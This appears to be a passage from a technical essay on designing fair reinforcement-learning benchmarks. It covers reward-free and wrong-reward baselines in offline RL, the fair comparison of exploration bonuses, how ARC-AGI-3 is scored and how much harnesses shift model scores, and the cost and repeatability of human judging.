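where S is the method's score, S₀ is the best reward-free score and S_E is the expert's. Suppose an expert scores 3,000 on Hopper and a constant reward gives 1,000. A method that scores 2,000 then gets 0.50 instead of 0.67, and one that scores 1,000 gets 0 instead of 0.33. If S₀ is as high as S_E, the task can't measure learning from people at all.

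The baseline shows only that the score doesn't require people's answers. A method that gets a zero may still have learned to stand entirely from those answers, in a task where a constant reward would have taught it the same thing.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Clues can also come from the training data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything for itself. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that such agents can behave well even when the reward in the recordings is zero, random or the opposite of the true one.

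The first part of their explanation is pessimism. Many offline algorithms assume that unfamiliar actions will turn out badly, because the agent can't test them. One algorithm they use subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that appears n times in the data. This is a count bonus with its sign reversed, and it encourages the agent to stay in situations that the data covers. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

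Suppose every recorded reward is zero, and the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 per step forever once the agent leaves the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, those penalties total −100 at the moment of leaving. Measured from the start, leaving at step 20 is worth −100 × 0.99²⁰ = −81.8, leaving at step 200 is worth −13.4, and never leaving is worth 0. The penalty therefore favors the route with the longest recorded future, even though the recorded rewards are the same on every route.

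The other part is a bias in the data. Experimenters often stop recording when a robot falls or makes a dangerous mistake, so the longest recordings tend to show the best behaviour. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world containing a key and some lava. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, while the key is an absorbing state where the agent can stay forever. The pessimistic agent reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, but an agent that copied the recordings failed.

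Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used 15 sets of recordings of simulated walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks. For Hopper and Walker2d, they removed the transitions that marked the end of an episode whenever they trained with wrong rewards, so the agents didn't see a failure signal. The results on the walking robots depended heavily on the data:

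| Recordings | Do longer recordings show better behaviour? | Results with wrong rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper and Walker2d, medium skill | Yes, strongly | The two most clearly pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally did well, and in a few cases beat training on the true reward |
| Hopper and Walker2d, many different policies | Less strongly | Generally worse than with the true reward |
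| HalfCheetah, non-expert | No, all last 1,000 steps | In most cases, at best about as good as the recorded behaviour |
| Walker2d and HalfCheetah, expert | Not clearly | Expert level with all five algorithms, since staying within the data means acting like the expert |

The robot-arm tasks had a similar bias. Successful recordings ended with a termination signal, which the algorithms treated as if the recording continued forever, while unsuccessful ones timed out after 500 steps. When trained on wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as an agent that copied the recordings, even on 50 goals that hadn't appeared in training.

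To measure how much a dataset helps in this way, Li and colleagues propose the score

data bias = J\*/max(J\* − J_worst, 0)

where J\* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest true return among agents trained with zero, random and reversed rewards. If J\* is 100, a worst return of 0 gives a bias of 1, a worst return of 50 gives 2, and a worst return of 90 gives 10. If the worst agent does as well as J\*, the bias is infinite. With ATAC, the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d both had infinite bias.

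The score depends on the algorithm as well as the data, because a less pessimistic learner may fail where ATAC succeeds. Testing only three wrong rewards may also miss a fourth that would do more damage, so the estimate can be too high. Li and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results with wrong rewards beside the result with the true reward.

Recordings from many different policies give an agent more ways to stay within the data, both good and bad, so it needs a better reward to choose between them. A designer who wants to test reward learning from recordings should therefore prefer varied data, and an exploration bonus is one way to collect it. Narrow recordings of safe behaviour may be better for someone who has no good reward and wants a working robot.

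### Comparing exploration methods fairly

A test of exploration can keep the task reward, but it has to separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of everything else in the agent. On *Venture*, for example, comparing Rainbow plus RND with plain Rainbow shows that the bonus has almost no effect, but comparing it with PPO alone would make the bonus look very effective.

Both versions also need the same amount of play and tuning. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the bonus but uses the default settings for the baseline, the version with the bonus has 20 chances to score well by luck. A bonus weight chosen on a single game also may not suit other games. It is fairer to tune the weight on several games, including some where points come easily, then fix it and test it on games that weren't used for tuning.

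Results on easy games matter because a bonus can lower the score there, and a designer with a new task may not know which kind it is. Imagine a bonus that doubles the score on 7 hard games and halves it on 53 easy ones. On the hard games alone, the average ratio to the baseline is 2. Over all 60 games it is

(7 × 2 + 53 × 0.5)/60 = 0.68

and the median is 0.5. The median and the number of games that improved also keep one game with a tiny baseline from dominating the result.

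It also helps to publish how often random play succeeds. Otherwise, whether a game counts as "hard exploration" depends on which algorithms had failed on it when someone made the list. ARC-AGI-3 measured this success rate before accepting a game.

### ARC-AGI-3: an environment that confirms success

ARC-AGI-3's small puzzle games fall between the two kinds of test. They come without instructions, but a level ends when the player solves it, so an agent can discover the goal by trying things. It couldn't do that if the goal were to make a beautiful waterfall. The 1/K limit on agents without a goal doesn't apply, because success changes what the agent sees.

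The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to keep players from winning by luck. They ran programs that pressed random buttons for up to a million steps, and these programs were not supposed to solve any level after the first. A random player should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The opening levels are deliberately easy, and in one public game random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

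Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. These first attempts also set the standard for efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

This is the official scorer's formula as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The Foundation's paper puts the square outside the cap, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. An unsolved level scores zero.

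| Agent's actions, compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
| --- | --- |
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Three times as many | 11% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

Official tests stop the agent after five times the number of actions a person needed. Suppose a level has 300 reachable states with 5 actions in each, and a person solves it in 20 actions. A program that tries all 1,500 state-action pairs would score 0.02% if the test didn't stop it after 100 actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this scoring a quadratic penalty on exploration. The human count includes the person's own exploring, though, so an agent can explore as much as people do and still get full marks. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only actions in the game count.

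Later levels have more weight in the score. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then fails gets 6/15, or 40%. An agent that solves all five but takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. The number of levels solved is also worth reporting, because the main score can rank an agent that finishes the game below one that doesn't.

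Search did fairly well in the preview competition of July and August 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. Blind Squirrel, which built a map of the screens it had seen, came second with 6.71%. According to the Foundation, both searched as widely as possible, hoping to find a winning combination by chance. When the full benchmark opened in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. The preview used only three hidden games and the official test uses 55 others, so these scores don't show that search was better.

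Scores have risen very quickly since then, and they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
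| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official, no tools | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September | Standard | 54.8% |
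| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's own harness did much the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. An agent with no record of why it tried something may have to try it again, and each repeat lowers its score. So the gap of 36 to 45 percentage points between Astra's harnesses doesn't mean the model became better at choosing what to explore.

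The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% and 38.3%, may not be directly comparable. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, but the second result is nearly five times the first, so they may come from different sets of games.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The Foundation's early tests show why he rejects them. A harness developed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The researchers had built the harness around a few public games, and its strategy worked on some new games but failed completely on others.

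A high score can also come from practice on similar puzzles. Opus 5 is newer than the benchmark's format, so it could have had such practice. The Decoder reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on the benchmark. On one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained it on similar puzzles, but only new games can detect such training, which a reward-free baseline would miss. New games are also needed because Astra scores 99.9% on the current ones, which can no longer separate the best agents in their strongest set-ups.

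### Matching the baseline to the task

| Kind of task | What it can test | Baselines it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game with rare points | Exploration | The same agent without a bonus, and random play |
| Game with frequent points | What a bonus costs | The same agent without a bonus, with weights tuned on other games |
| Game or robot task with the reward hidden | Learning from people, if few clues remain | Constant rewards of both signs, an exploration bonus alone, and fixed-length episodes |
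| Fixed recordings | Learning from a reward | Zero, random and reversed rewards, and an agent that copies the recordings |
| Puzzle without instructions | Exploration and working out a goal that the game confirms | Blind search with the same action limit, people on their first attempt, and the same model in each harness |
| Language model with checkable answers | Exploration and reasoning | Training on random rewards, and the untrained model with the same number of attempts |
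| Open-ended task that people judge | Learning from people | A random agent, an agent that copies demonstrations, hand-written scripts, and skilled people |

Scripts belong in the last row because they did most of the building for the winner of BASALT 2022. Without a script-only baseline, a reader can't tell how much of such an agent's goal came from learning and how much from its programmers.

### The price of human judges

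Human judging costs less than its reputation suggests. In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, people needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would take about 5 hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The 2022 BASALT judges watched whole videos and took far longer, 273 hours in all, which would cost about $2,000 at the same wage. Skilled judges would cost more, but a single test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost between $17,000 and $26,000, depending on the harness.

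The ARC Prize Foundation also paid people, but before its benchmark opened. It recorded 486 participants and gave each $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they solved. If each attended one session, the fixed fees alone were between $56,000 and $68,000. A program can now score any number of agents against the recorded baseline, whereas every new agent on BASALT needs new human judgements.

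Results that depend on human judges are harder to repeat. Shah and colleagues expect a second group of judges to give similar results overall, but not exactly the same answers. How similar depends partly on the number of comparisons. If judges prefer agent A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so A may be no better. If they prefer it in 240 of 400, the interval runs from about 55% to 65%. At the pace of the 2022 judges, 400 comparisons take about 36 hours.

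Scores from different years also need a common reference. A benchmark can keep videos of some old agents and human players and mix them into every new round of judging. If the new judges rank the old videos differently, the standard has changed. Other researchers can also use the saved videos to repeat the judging without retraining the agents.

Judges may overlook qualities that the organisers care about. Shah and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem for a competition, because the entrants' aim is to satisfy the judges. It matters more if someone uses the results to claim that an agent does what its designer wants.

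Fixed criteria like Ryu and colleagues' are repeatable and nearly free. They can't replace judges on the waterfall task, but they could reduce the judges' work. A program can reject every video in which the agent never pours the water, so people only have to judge the rest for beauty.
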